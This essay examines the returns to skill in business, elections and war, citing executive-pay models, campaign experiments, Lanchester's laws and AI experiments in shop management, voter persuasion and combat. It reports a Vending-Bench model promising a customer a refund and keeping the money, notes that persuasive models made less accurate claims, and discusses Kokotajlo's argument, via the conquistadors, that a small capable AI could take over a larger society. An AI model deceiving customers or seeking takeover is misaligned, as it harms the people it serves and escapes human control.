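A founder can be irreplaceable without being unusually clever. If only the founder knows the customers and the reasons for how the firm works, a more intelligent replacement could take years to catch up. The founder studies are strong evidence that one person can control much of a small firm's results, but weaker evidence that greater intelligence would improve those results.

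### Small differences in talent at large firms

As with managers of large funds, an executive at a large firm needs very little extra talent to be worth a great deal of money. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, model a firm's earnings as

earnings = baseline earnings × (1 + C × T)

where T is the executive's talent and C is how strongly talent affects earnings. The same talent adds more dollars at a larger firm, so the largest firms outbid the others for the best people. Each firm pays a small premium over the next smaller one to get a slightly better executive, and these premiums add up along the ranking.

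Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to data on American companies and estimated that replacing the 250th-best executive with the best one would increase the firm's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more. That increase is $16 million at a company worth $100 billion and $160,000 at one worth $1 billion. The model can also explain why executives' pay rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, since the value of large companies rose sixfold too.

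Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay rather than measuring it, assuming that firms compete freely for executives. If friendly boards overpay, differences in pay reveal less about talent. In a follow-up, *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that pay fell by 28% between 2007 and 2009 while firm values fell by 17%, and that both recovered by about a fifth over the next two years. That fits the model, but boards that overpaid by a constant proportion would produce a similar pattern.

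The figure of 0.016% may be compatible with share prices moving several per cent when an executive dies, because talent in the model means expected talent, judged from an executive's record so far. Boards may see almost no difference between two leading candidates who go on to perform very differently, perhaps because one suits the firm better. The deaths also include those of executives whom investors thought overpaid or too powerful to dismiss, and the model includes no such executives.

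### Executives unlike any in the data

All of this research compares people who got the job. Large firms choose executives with similar careers, and when one dies, the board usually finds someone similar. As with fund managers, the data therefore can't show what a far more capable executive would achieve.

Such an executive might still have to work with the same staff, customers and competitors, and so gain little. But the share of a firm's results that depends on one decision-maker isn't fixed. Human executives delegate most decisions because they have time for only a few. An AI system that could set every price, answer every supplier and review every contract might control much more of a firm than any person in these studies did.

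Small experiments have put AI systems in charge of nearly all of a business's decisions. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, simulates a vending-machine business. The AI starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. The models rarely recovered from these mistakes.

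Newer models did better in a second version, which covers a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could earn. The final balance also reflects more than skill, since the model promised one customer a refund and then kept the money.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online.

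In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools, and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also appointed another AI as the shop's chief executive. This AI approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its chief executive. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seems to have helped more.

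## How much political skill can move an election

A chief executive can give orders to staff, but a candidate has to persuade millions of voters. Most of them have voted before, usually for the same party, and can judge without a campaign whether they are better off than four years ago. Party loyalty, the economy and incumbency are among what political scientists call election fundamentals, the conditions that predict results before any campaigning.

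### Swinging polls and predictable results

In 1988 Michael Dukakis at one point led George Bush by 17 percentage points in the polls, then lost the presidential election by 8. Yet political scientists could forecast such results from the fundamentals months ahead, to within a few points. Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, tried to explain why polls varied so much when results were so predictable. They used 49 polls from the 1988 campaign, with more than 67,000 respondents, and older polls going back to 1952.

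Gelman and King's explanation, which they say they can't prove, is that people give pollsters poorly informed answers early on. During the campaign they learn where the candidates stand, and by election day they vote according to what the paper calls their enlightened preferences. Several more obvious explanations failed. Changing the wording of the question hardly affected Bush's support. The share of undecided voters rose and fell together among Democrats and Republicans, so people weren't refusing to answer when their own candidate was doing badly. If Gelman and King are right, voters need a campaign to inform them, but its gaffes and clever attacks matter little.

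In a companion essay, *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, Gelman and King compare forecasts based on fundamentals with polls taken at about the same stage of each race. The political scientist Steven Rosenstone made the 1984 and 1988 forecasts, and Gelman and King made the 1992 forecast. The errors are in percentage points of the Democrat's share of the two-party vote.

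| Election | Error of the forecast | Average error of the polls |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 1988 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1992 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The forecasters were probably lucky to come this close. In 1992 Gelman and King expected Bill Clinton to get 53.1% of the two-party vote and gave him an 85% chance of winning. Assuming the popular vote decides the winner, those two numbers imply a typical error of about 3 points. A forecast that uncertain would land within 0.3 points of the result only about one time in twelve.

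Other models did worse. The American Prospect's *Forecasting Follies* reports that Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice, two of the most respected forecasters, predicted in 1992 that Bush would win with 57.5% of the electoral votes, but Clinton won with 68.8%. In 2000 the leading models predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote comfortably. He won it by only half a point and lost the presidency. Fundamentals leave a few points unexplained, and campaigning could account for some of them.

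### What one more contact achieves

Campaigns have let researchers test their methods on real voters. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies of their own. For the new studies, they partnered with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In a typical experiment, the organisation recruited voters into an online survey that covered many subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters and delivered, at random, either a case for a candidate or a placebo message. Later surveys measured whether the two groups planned to vote differently.

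In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact had an average effect close to zero on vote choice. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the existing experiments was that it persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. After adding their own studies, they estimated the effect of personal contact, such as a visit or phone call, at 0.58 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.5 to 1.66.

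These canvassers were good at their job, so incompetence doesn't explain the result near zero. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so they have more reason to listen to canvassers. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could also persuade voters on ballot measures, which don't have party labels either.

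The effect of campaigning also depends on timing. In four studies of general elections, mailers, television advertisements or canvassing raised support by 3 to 6 points when campaigns used them early and researchers measured the effect immediately. When researchers measured the same voters again nearer the election, the effect had largely disappeared. In three of these studies, campaigns used the same methods again late in the race, and they no longer had a clear effect even at first.

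The few exceptions involved unusual effort. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, telling them that the Republican senator often disagreed. The letters moved the vote by about 4 points. In 2016, Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters would respond. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) reports that in one state, choosing whom to visit this way brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polling, experience and intuition. Kalla and Broockman warn that a few successes among so many studies could be flukes. If the effects are real, the useful skill was finding the right voters, and experienced campaigners couldn't do that by judgement alone.

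### Better and worse advertisements

Skill could matter a lot even if the average effect of advertisements is small, if brilliant ones won votes and bad ones lost them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential race in *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020). In 59 experiments with 34,000 people, they showed some participants one or two of 49 campaign advertisements and others an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

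The effects varied little. Attacks worked about as well as praise, independents were no easier to sway than party supporters, and it made little difference who paid for the advertisement. But each experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants, too few to detect a difference of a point or so between two advertisements.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) did find differences in a much larger archive of 146 experiments, which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The table gives the effects on voting intentions in percentage points. "Down-ballot" races are those for offices below the presidency.

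| Races | Average effect | Standard deviation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These differences are small but useful. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of five advertisements will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. For a down-ballot campaign in 2020, its effect would be 1.2 + 1.16 × 0.5, or about 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 for a typical advertisement. Making 100 advertisements and finding the best would raise the effect only to about 2.5 points. Real tests are imperfect, so a campaign would gain somewhat less.

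Hewitt and colleagues checked common beliefs among academics and consultants, such as that advertisements work better when they are negative, give new facts or provoke anger. None of these beliefs reliably predicted which advertisements would succeed, and features that seemed to help in 2018 didn't help in 2020. Testing was a better guide than theory, and in the team's simulations campaigns often benefited from spending more than 10% of their media budget on experiments.

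Rich campaigns gain the most from testing advertisements, just as a manager's skill is worth more in a larger fund. An advertisement that works 50% better is worth an extra $5 million to a campaign that spends $10 million on airtime, but only $25,000 to one that spends $50,000, and that may not cover the cost of the tests.

The effects in the table are also far larger than those in real elections. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects some of the paper's figures but keeps its estimate that effects in surveys are about 100 times those in the field. On that estimate, an average effect of 1.5 points in a survey corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field. People in a survey watch the whole advertisement and answer questions immediately afterwards. Voters at home may leave the room, see the other side's reply or forget the advertisement by November.

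### No campaign at all

An experiment that tests the effect of one more leaflet can't show what would happen to a party that printed none. Suppose each party's whole campaign is worth 5 percentage points of the vote when its opponent does nothing. If both campaign equally well, the effects cancel, and a forecast based on fundamentals looks perfect. A party that stopped campaigning because it concluded that campaigns were useless would lose 5 points.

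Gelman and King suspect that something like this happens in presidential elections, where both sides have plenty of money and their party's best advisers. They expect forecasts based on fundamentals to do badly when one side's campaign is much stronger, as often happens in referendums and local races. If so, we can learn as little about the value of skill from an election between two excellent campaigns as from a chess match between two equally strong grandmasters.

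Kalla and Broockman point out that opposing campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the near-zero results in the field experiments. The opposing campaign didn't know which voters were in which group, so it couldn't reply only to those who had received the message. But many tiny effects could add up. If each of 30 contacts raised a candidate's support by 0.1 points, the total would be 3 points, and even the pooled experiments are too imprecise to detect an effect of 0.1. Kalla and Broockman accept this possibility and suggest that parties randomise whole strategies across districts to test it.

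Their experiments also leave out much of what people mean by political skill. A shrewd candidate can change an unpopular position, or get reporters to cover a subject that hurts the opponent. Campaigns can also get more of their existing supporters to vote. Working America's canvassers raised turnout by about 2 percentage points in North Carolina in 2016, so their visits probably gained more votes by raising turnout than by changing minds.

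### When one point is enough

A candidate can win by a single vote, so a tiny effect can decide who governs. The table assumes a race between two candidates and a forecast with a typical error of 3 points, like Gelman and King's in 1992. It shows how much a campaign gains if greater skill adds one percentage point to its share of the vote.

| Expected share of the vote | Chance of winning | Chance with one more point |
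|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 9% |
| 48% | 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 52% | 75% | 84% |
| 55% | 95% | 98% |

The extra point raises the chance of winning by 13 percentage points in an even race, but by only 3 or 4 when one side is far ahead. Returns to campaigning skill can therefore be flat when measured in votes and fairly steep when measured in power, but the steep returns occur only in close races.

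George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. Gore would have won if 269 Bush voters had switched to him. At one vote per 800 contacts, that would have taken about 215,000 more contacts, which a well-funded campaign could manage. But a rainstorm or a confusing ballot could also have changed 269 votes, and even a very skilled campaign can't arrange for the race to be that close.

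### Conversations with AI

A chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can respond to a particular voter's objections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), people talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that more than 2,000 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters had moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point preference scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved by more than 2 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

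The effects were larger among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part before their countries' 2025 elections. In many cases, opposition voters moved by 10 points or more (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). These points measure preference, not vote share, so someone whose liking for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

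*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual helped less. Presenting many factual claims worked best, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most persuasive model shifted opinion by around 25 points among people who had disagreed with it.

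Those results concern opinions on issues, which are easier to change than the choice between a Republican and a Democrat. They also suggest that a more capable general-purpose model won't automatically be a much better persuader. But AI may already be more persuasive than the best people. The main finding of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is stated in its title. That doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

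The effects last longer than those of most advertisements. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, and in Hackenburg's experiments over a third of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. A campaign that started its conversations early might keep some of the benefit until election day. However, nobody was trying to win the same people back during these follow-ups.

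Getting voters to talk is probably the greatest difficulty. The participants had agreed to a conversation, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that they knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics. If a conversation changes 4 votes in 100 but only 2% of voters are willing to have one, the result moves by 0.08 percentage points, or by less than 0.03 if only a third of the effect lasts. People who already ask a chatbot about politics are much easier to reach, so the company that runs it may have an opportunity that campaigns lack.

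So far, AI has a modest cost advantage in persuading voters. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments that estimated the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The traditional methods were equally persuasive and are currently easier to use on a large scale. Campaigns on both sides can buy chatbots, so any gain may cancel out. No study seems to have examined yet whether AI persuasion changed votes in the US midterms of November 2026.

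### What a change of leader is worth

A small shift in votes matters more if it puts a very different leader in charge. Comparing economic growth under different leaders is misleading, because growth also affects who stays in power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* gives the example of American presidents, who are less likely to win re-election during a recession. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem much as the studies of chief executives did, by looking at leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident.

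Growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) interpret the results to mean that leaders' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grows by 4.5% a year instead of 3% is about 16% larger after ten years. By comparison, the most skilful advertisement changes a tiny fraction of the vote.

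The effects were strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints, so an American election may matter less for growth than the average figure suggests. The effects also aren't evidence that better leaders were more intelligent, since growth could differ because leaders had different goals or allies. Even with decades of data, Easterly and Pennings found few individual leaders whose contribution to growth was statistically distinguishable from zero. Voters may therefore have a lot at stake in choosing a leader and still have little idea which candidate would be better for the economy.

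## How far skill makes up for numbers in war

A candidate who wins by one vote takes office, but an army that barely wins a battle may be too weak to fight the next one. Opposing armies also rarely start with equal forces, unlike chess players. How steep the returns to skill are in war therefore depends on how much better a small force has to be to beat a large one.

### Lanchester's two laws

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the best-known answer during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts with a red force of R units and a green force of G units, where a unit might be a soldier or a tank. Everyone can see and aim at everyone else. Each red unit destroys r green units per hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

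dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

The constant never changes sign, so the side with the larger term at the start wins a fight to the finish. A force's strength is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". If green has half as many units as red, each green unit must be four times as effective (g = 4r) for the sides to be even. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

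The linear law describes forces that fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does. A blind shot is more likely to hit something when more enemies are there, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG

Dividing again gives r dR = g dG, so rR − gG is constant. Under this law, a force half the size needs only twice the effectiveness to match its opponent. Lanchester also applied the law to ancient hand-to-hand combat, where a soldier could fight only one opponent at a time and the extra men in the larger army had to wait.

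The table shows what happens when 500 units fight 1,000 to the finish.

| Effectiveness of each unit in the smaller force | Aimed fire (square law) | Blind fire or hand-to-hand (linear law) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Larger force wins with 707 left | Even |
| 3 times | Larger force wins with 500 left | Smaller force wins with 167 left |
| 4 times | Even | Smaller force wins with 250 left |
| 6 times | Smaller force wins with 289 left | Smaller force wins with 333 left |

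A good commander can change these results without improving a single soldier. Suppose the 500 are three times as effective as their 1,000 enemies, which isn't enough to win under the square law. If they can fight the enemy as two separate groups of 500, one after the other, they win with 289 left. MacKay also suggests hiding tanks at the edge of a wood, so that they can aim while the enemy has to fire blindly. Making up for numbers in an open fight takes a large advantage in raw quality, but skill at choosing how to fight can make a smaller advantage enough.

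### How well the laws fit real battles

The best fit comes from Iwo Jima in 1945. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), a recent analysis found that the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in its data, but a logarithmic law accounted for 94% and the linear law for 90%. The classic test used daily American troop numbers over 36 days, and many curves will fit the numbers of a force that shrinks fairly steadily.

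The basic laws fit badly at Kursk, the huge tank battle of 1943, even when researchers divided it into phases. MacKay finds this unsurprising because the square law assumes constant slaughter with no tactics, and few people keep careful daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably cover many separate small fights.

Analysts have also tried replacing the square with the exponent that fits best. One study of many battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of about 0.7, so a force half the size would need to be only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as effective. But the best exponent varies so much between battles that a general could not use it to predict the next one. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) adds that nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the rule that an attacker needs three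 times the defender's numbers. The equations are useful for working out the consequences of an assumed type of combat, but they are poor evidence of how far skill has made up for numbers in practice.

### Friction

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account of why calculation can't reliably predict how armies will perform. He used the word friction for the many small difficulties that make real war different from war on paper. Fog hides the enemy, rain delays a battalion, and any one soldier can hold up the rest. Each problem is minor, but together they can ruin a simple plan. He also thought that, of all human activities, war most resembled a game of cards, because chance affects all of it and most reports from the field are unreliable.

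Friction reduces the return to clever planning, since a brilliant plan and a decent one may depend on the same muddy road. It also favors armies that cope well when plans fail. Clausewitz believed that this ability came from combat experience, which thought could not replace.

Clausewitz wrote that in the Europe of his day, even the most talented general would find it very difficult to beat an enemy twice as strong. He attributed this partly to the similarity of European armies, which had much the same weapons and training. His explanation is close to Mauboussin's paradox of skill, and it leaves open what a general could do with an army unlike the others.

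### Biddle's modern system

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that armies still differ enormously in how they use their resources. His book *Military Power* (Biddle, 2006; first published 2004) reports that standard measures of military capability predict real outcomes no better than coin flips. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most experts overestimated American losses by a factor of more than ten, and some official projections were over 200 times too high.

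Biddle's explanation is force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1914, firepower had made it suicidal to advance in a mass across open ground, and by 1918 armies had developed what Biddle calls the modern system. Small units move independently between cover while others fire to keep the enemy under cover, and commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. In Lanchester's terms, an army that stays hidden and dispersed prevents the enemy from using aimed fire, which removes much of the benefit of numbers.

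Biddle picked two battles whose outcomes should have been easy to predict from numbers and technology. Conditions in March 1918 strongly favoured the defence, yet Germany's Operation Michael broke through. In Normandy in July 1944, conditions strongly favoured the attacker, yet the Germans stopped Britain's Operation Goodwood. Biddle also used a Pentagon simulation to rerun a tank battle from the Gulf War, changing the technology or the tactics in seven ways. The results again fitted his theory better than explanations based on equipment alone.

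The statistical evidence is less direct, because no data set recorded how armies fought and Biddle had to use proxies for force employment. The theory covers only conventional land operations, not guerrilla or naval war.

A rival explanation is wealth. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) describes the political scientist Michael Beckley's study of 381 battles since 1900. Income per head was the best single predictor of the winner, while army size and defence budgets predicted it no better than chance. Richer countries have better technology and more educated officers. They may also find the modern system easier to learn, in which case Biddle and Beckley are partly measuring the same thing.

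If Biddle is right, returns to military skill are steep between an army that has mastered the modern system and one that hasn't, but much flatter between two armies that have both mastered it. This skill belongs to a whole organisation, though, so a brilliant strategist who took command of an army without it could not supply it by thinking harder. Building it takes long training and requires giving junior officers the freedom to act alone, which some governments are afraid to do.

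### Rating generals

During the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project, what made a general great. Groves said it was winning five battles in a row, and that about three generals in a hundred had done so. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, repeat Fermi's answer that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would win five in a row.

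Fermi's calculation shows that Groves's standard was too low, but it doesn't show that generals lack skill. It assumes that every general gets five battles, but many would lose their command after two defeats.

In 2017 the blogger Ethan Arsht ranked generals using a method from baseball. He took thousands of battles from Wikipedia, predicted each result from the sizes of the armies, and credited each general with the difference between the actual and predicted results. Napoleon came first by a wide margin. But the score is a running total, so it favours generals who fought often, and they were usually the ones who won. Napoleon also gets credit for what his soldiers contributed. Two equally able generals would get different scores if one could refuse battle on bad ground and the other had orders to attack.

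Fighter pilots provide better data because there were thousands of them. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied 2,894 German pilots of the First World War, who recorded 6,759 victories and 810 defeats. Many of those victories were against weaker aircraft, and some were probably double-counted. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", won 80 fights. If every pilot had the same 10.7% chance of losing each recorded fight, there would still be about a 29% chance that at least one of them would win 80 in a row.

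Pilots differed in skill. About 25% lost their first recorded fight, but only 7% of those who reached a fifth fight lost it, because weak pilots had died or the survivors had learned. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that Richthofen had about a 2.5% chance of losing each fight, and that roughly a quarter of the pilots were at least as good. They conclude that the top scores came mostly from luck.

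That conclusion is fair for the ranking of the aces, but the same numbers imply steep returns to skill below that level. A pilot with a 25% chance of losing each fight wins three on average before a defeat, while one with a 2.5% chance wins 39. Skill did much to decide who was among the several hundred excellent pilots, and luck decided which of them became famous.

The best evidence on army officers concerns captains. Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, followed 2.2 million Union soldiers through the American Civil War. They rated each captain by how few men deserted in weeks without fighting, then measured desertions in 19 major battles. On the day of battle and the two days after it, desertions rose by 2.5% under the better half of captains and by 4.3% under the worse half. The army did not assign good captains to loyal companies. When a captain's death brought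 in a better replacement, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7%.

A captain had more than three times as much influence on desertion as any general, according to Van Dam (2026), in *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem*. Van Dam infers that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than the reverse. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because generals decide where and when to fight, and desertion counts don't measure how well they do that. It also isn't evident that the best captains were the cleverest. They tended to lead from the front, and they died more often.

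### Winning battles and losing wars

Even a superior general may not win the war. The historian Cathal Nolan argues in *Do Generals Matter?* (2019) that major wars between modern powers usually go to the side that can absorb defeats, replace its losses and gather allies. Hannibal won at Cannae and Napoleon won at Austerlitz, but both eventually lost their wars.

Suppose two armies of 100,000 fight continuously, and the better one loses 10,000 soldiers a month while inflicting 20,000 losses. It can replace 5,000 a month, but its enemy can replace 20,000. After 20 months the better army has no soldiers left, and its enemy still has 100,000. To avoid this, the better army has to end the war quickly, persuade its enemy to give up, or cut off the enemy's reinforcements.

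Some aggressors have won quickly through skill. Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and captured the French emperor within weeks of going to war in 1870. It also kept other powers out of both wars, which means much of the relevant skill was diplomatic. Nolan accepts such exceptions and claims only that countries have won more often through endurance than through brilliance.

### Cortés and Pizarro

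The Spanish conquests look like the strongest evidence that skill can overcome numbers. In 1519 Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed him, took a huge ransom in gold and executed him.

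Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the development of AI, used these cases to dispute the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Steel, horses and guns helped the Spaniards but did not make them invincible. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the explanation is the cunning in strategy and diplomacy that they had gained from earlier conquests. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal although his enemies had similar weapons.

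Critics replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlan, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says it was as important to the city's fall as military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo answers that Cortés had already captured the emperor and found allies before the epidemic, and that Albuquerque succeeded without one. He argues that even if disease had removed 90% of the Aztecs' strength, they would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by 100 to one. One critic objected that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than that share of its power, because nobody is left to pass on orders.

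Local allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's reading. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés at the final siege. To match an enemy that outnumbers it 1,000 to one, a force needs units a thousand times as effective under the linear law and a million times as effective under the square law, but it needs no advantage if allies make the armies equal in size. Peru was also divided, since Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother.

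Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of the Spaniards' skill, and some of it surely was. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan and may have thought they were using Cortés. A small force can take over a large society much more easily if part of that society already wants to fight the rest.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures, but Hernando de Soto was one. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men, roughly as many as Cortés had, and with similar weapons. He had served under Pizarro in Peru, so he had more experience of conquest than Cortés had in 1519, and he too took local rulers hostage. But the region had no single empire whose ruler he could seize. De Soto conquered nothing and died on the expedition, and only about half his men got out.

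The Spanish conquests show that numbers alone don't make a society safe, so the returns to skill in war are not always flat. They are weaker evidence that modest superiority is usually enough to overcome larger numbers, because the value of the Spaniards' superiority depended heavily on the state of the societies they attacked.

### AI in battles and campaigns

AI first beat expert humans in narrow tactical contests. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program had its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors might not provide. In 2023, the University of Zurich's drone Swift, which used only its onboard camera and motion sensors, raced three champion pilots. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, although it couldn't recover from a crash as human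 pilots sometimes could. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi.

War games add hidden information and longer plans. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program for an online game in which each player gathers armies on a map, sees only nearby squares and wins by capturing the enemy general. The program played rated games on the public ladder against leading human players and the strongest earlier bots. Armies cancel one for one, so skill consists entirely of choosing where to gather them and when to strike. However, both players start with equal forces, so the program's success doesn't show how large a disadvantage it could overcome, which odds games do show in chess.

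*Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) tested software that predicted the enemy's moves and advised officers in simulated battles. Officers did better when they followed its advice, but the statistical confidence was only 81%, so the improvement could easily have been luck.

On the battlefield, the clearest gains have come from small drones in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised their success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%, mainly because a drone that steers itself doesn't need a radio link that the enemy can jam. If that made each drone five times as effective, a side could match an enemy with five times as many drones under the linear law, but only about 2.2 times as many under the square law. This is a large advantage if only one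 side has it, but Russia has been adding similar technology to its drones.

Campaigns are harder for AI to learn than dogfights. A program can practise millions of dogfights because the physics of flight is well understood and each fight has a clear winner. Practising a war requires a simulation of one, and in 2017 many of the US Army's combat simulations still used versions of Lanchester's equations. The Dupuy Institute notes that designers of combat models also tend to leave out force employment or treat it as constant. A program trained on such a model could become superhuman at winning in the simulation while learning little about how real armies break.

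A campaign also depends on things that no tactical program controls, such as the supply of shells and whether allies stay in the war. An AI could help with both by running factories more efficiently or advising diplomats, but the results would take months or years to appear, and the enemy would be trying to do the same.

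## What remains of an advantage when rivals have comparable AI

The outcome of a contest depends on how much better one side is than the other. If two enemies both have an AI that runs supply lines better than any human staff, both armies will be better supplied, but neither will necessarily gain ground. Similarly, if two chess players' Elo ratings both rise by 500 points, the expected score between them does not change.

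### The vanished .400 hitter

A technology that everyone can use may also narrow the gap in skill between rivals. Luck then decides more of the outcome, an effect known as the paradox of skill. If the technology instead helped the best players most, their lead would grow and luck would matter less.

In Stephen Jay Gould's example of the disappearance of baseball's .400 hitters (players who get a hit in four of every ten official at-bats), pitchers and fielders improved along with batters. The league average therefore stayed near .260, while individual averages clustered more closely around it.

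Suppose the standard deviation of batting averages falls from .035 to .028. A player four standard deviations above the league average of .260 hits .400 before the change and .372 after it. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of about .020 over 500 at-bats in both periods, so its share of the variance rises from 31% to 49%.

### Chess with engines allowed

Correspondence chess is the closest thing to an experiment in giving every competitor the same superhuman help. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines. Players also have days to consider a move, and the ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* lists a time limit of ten moves in 50 days.

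Jon Edwards was as worried as he was pleased to win the 32nd world correspondence chess championship. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with a score of +12 (12 more wins than losses), three points ahead of the field. Edwards needed only +2 to win. The table covers some of the years between, using ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and the tribute *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

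| Final | Years | Winner | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players | +1 |

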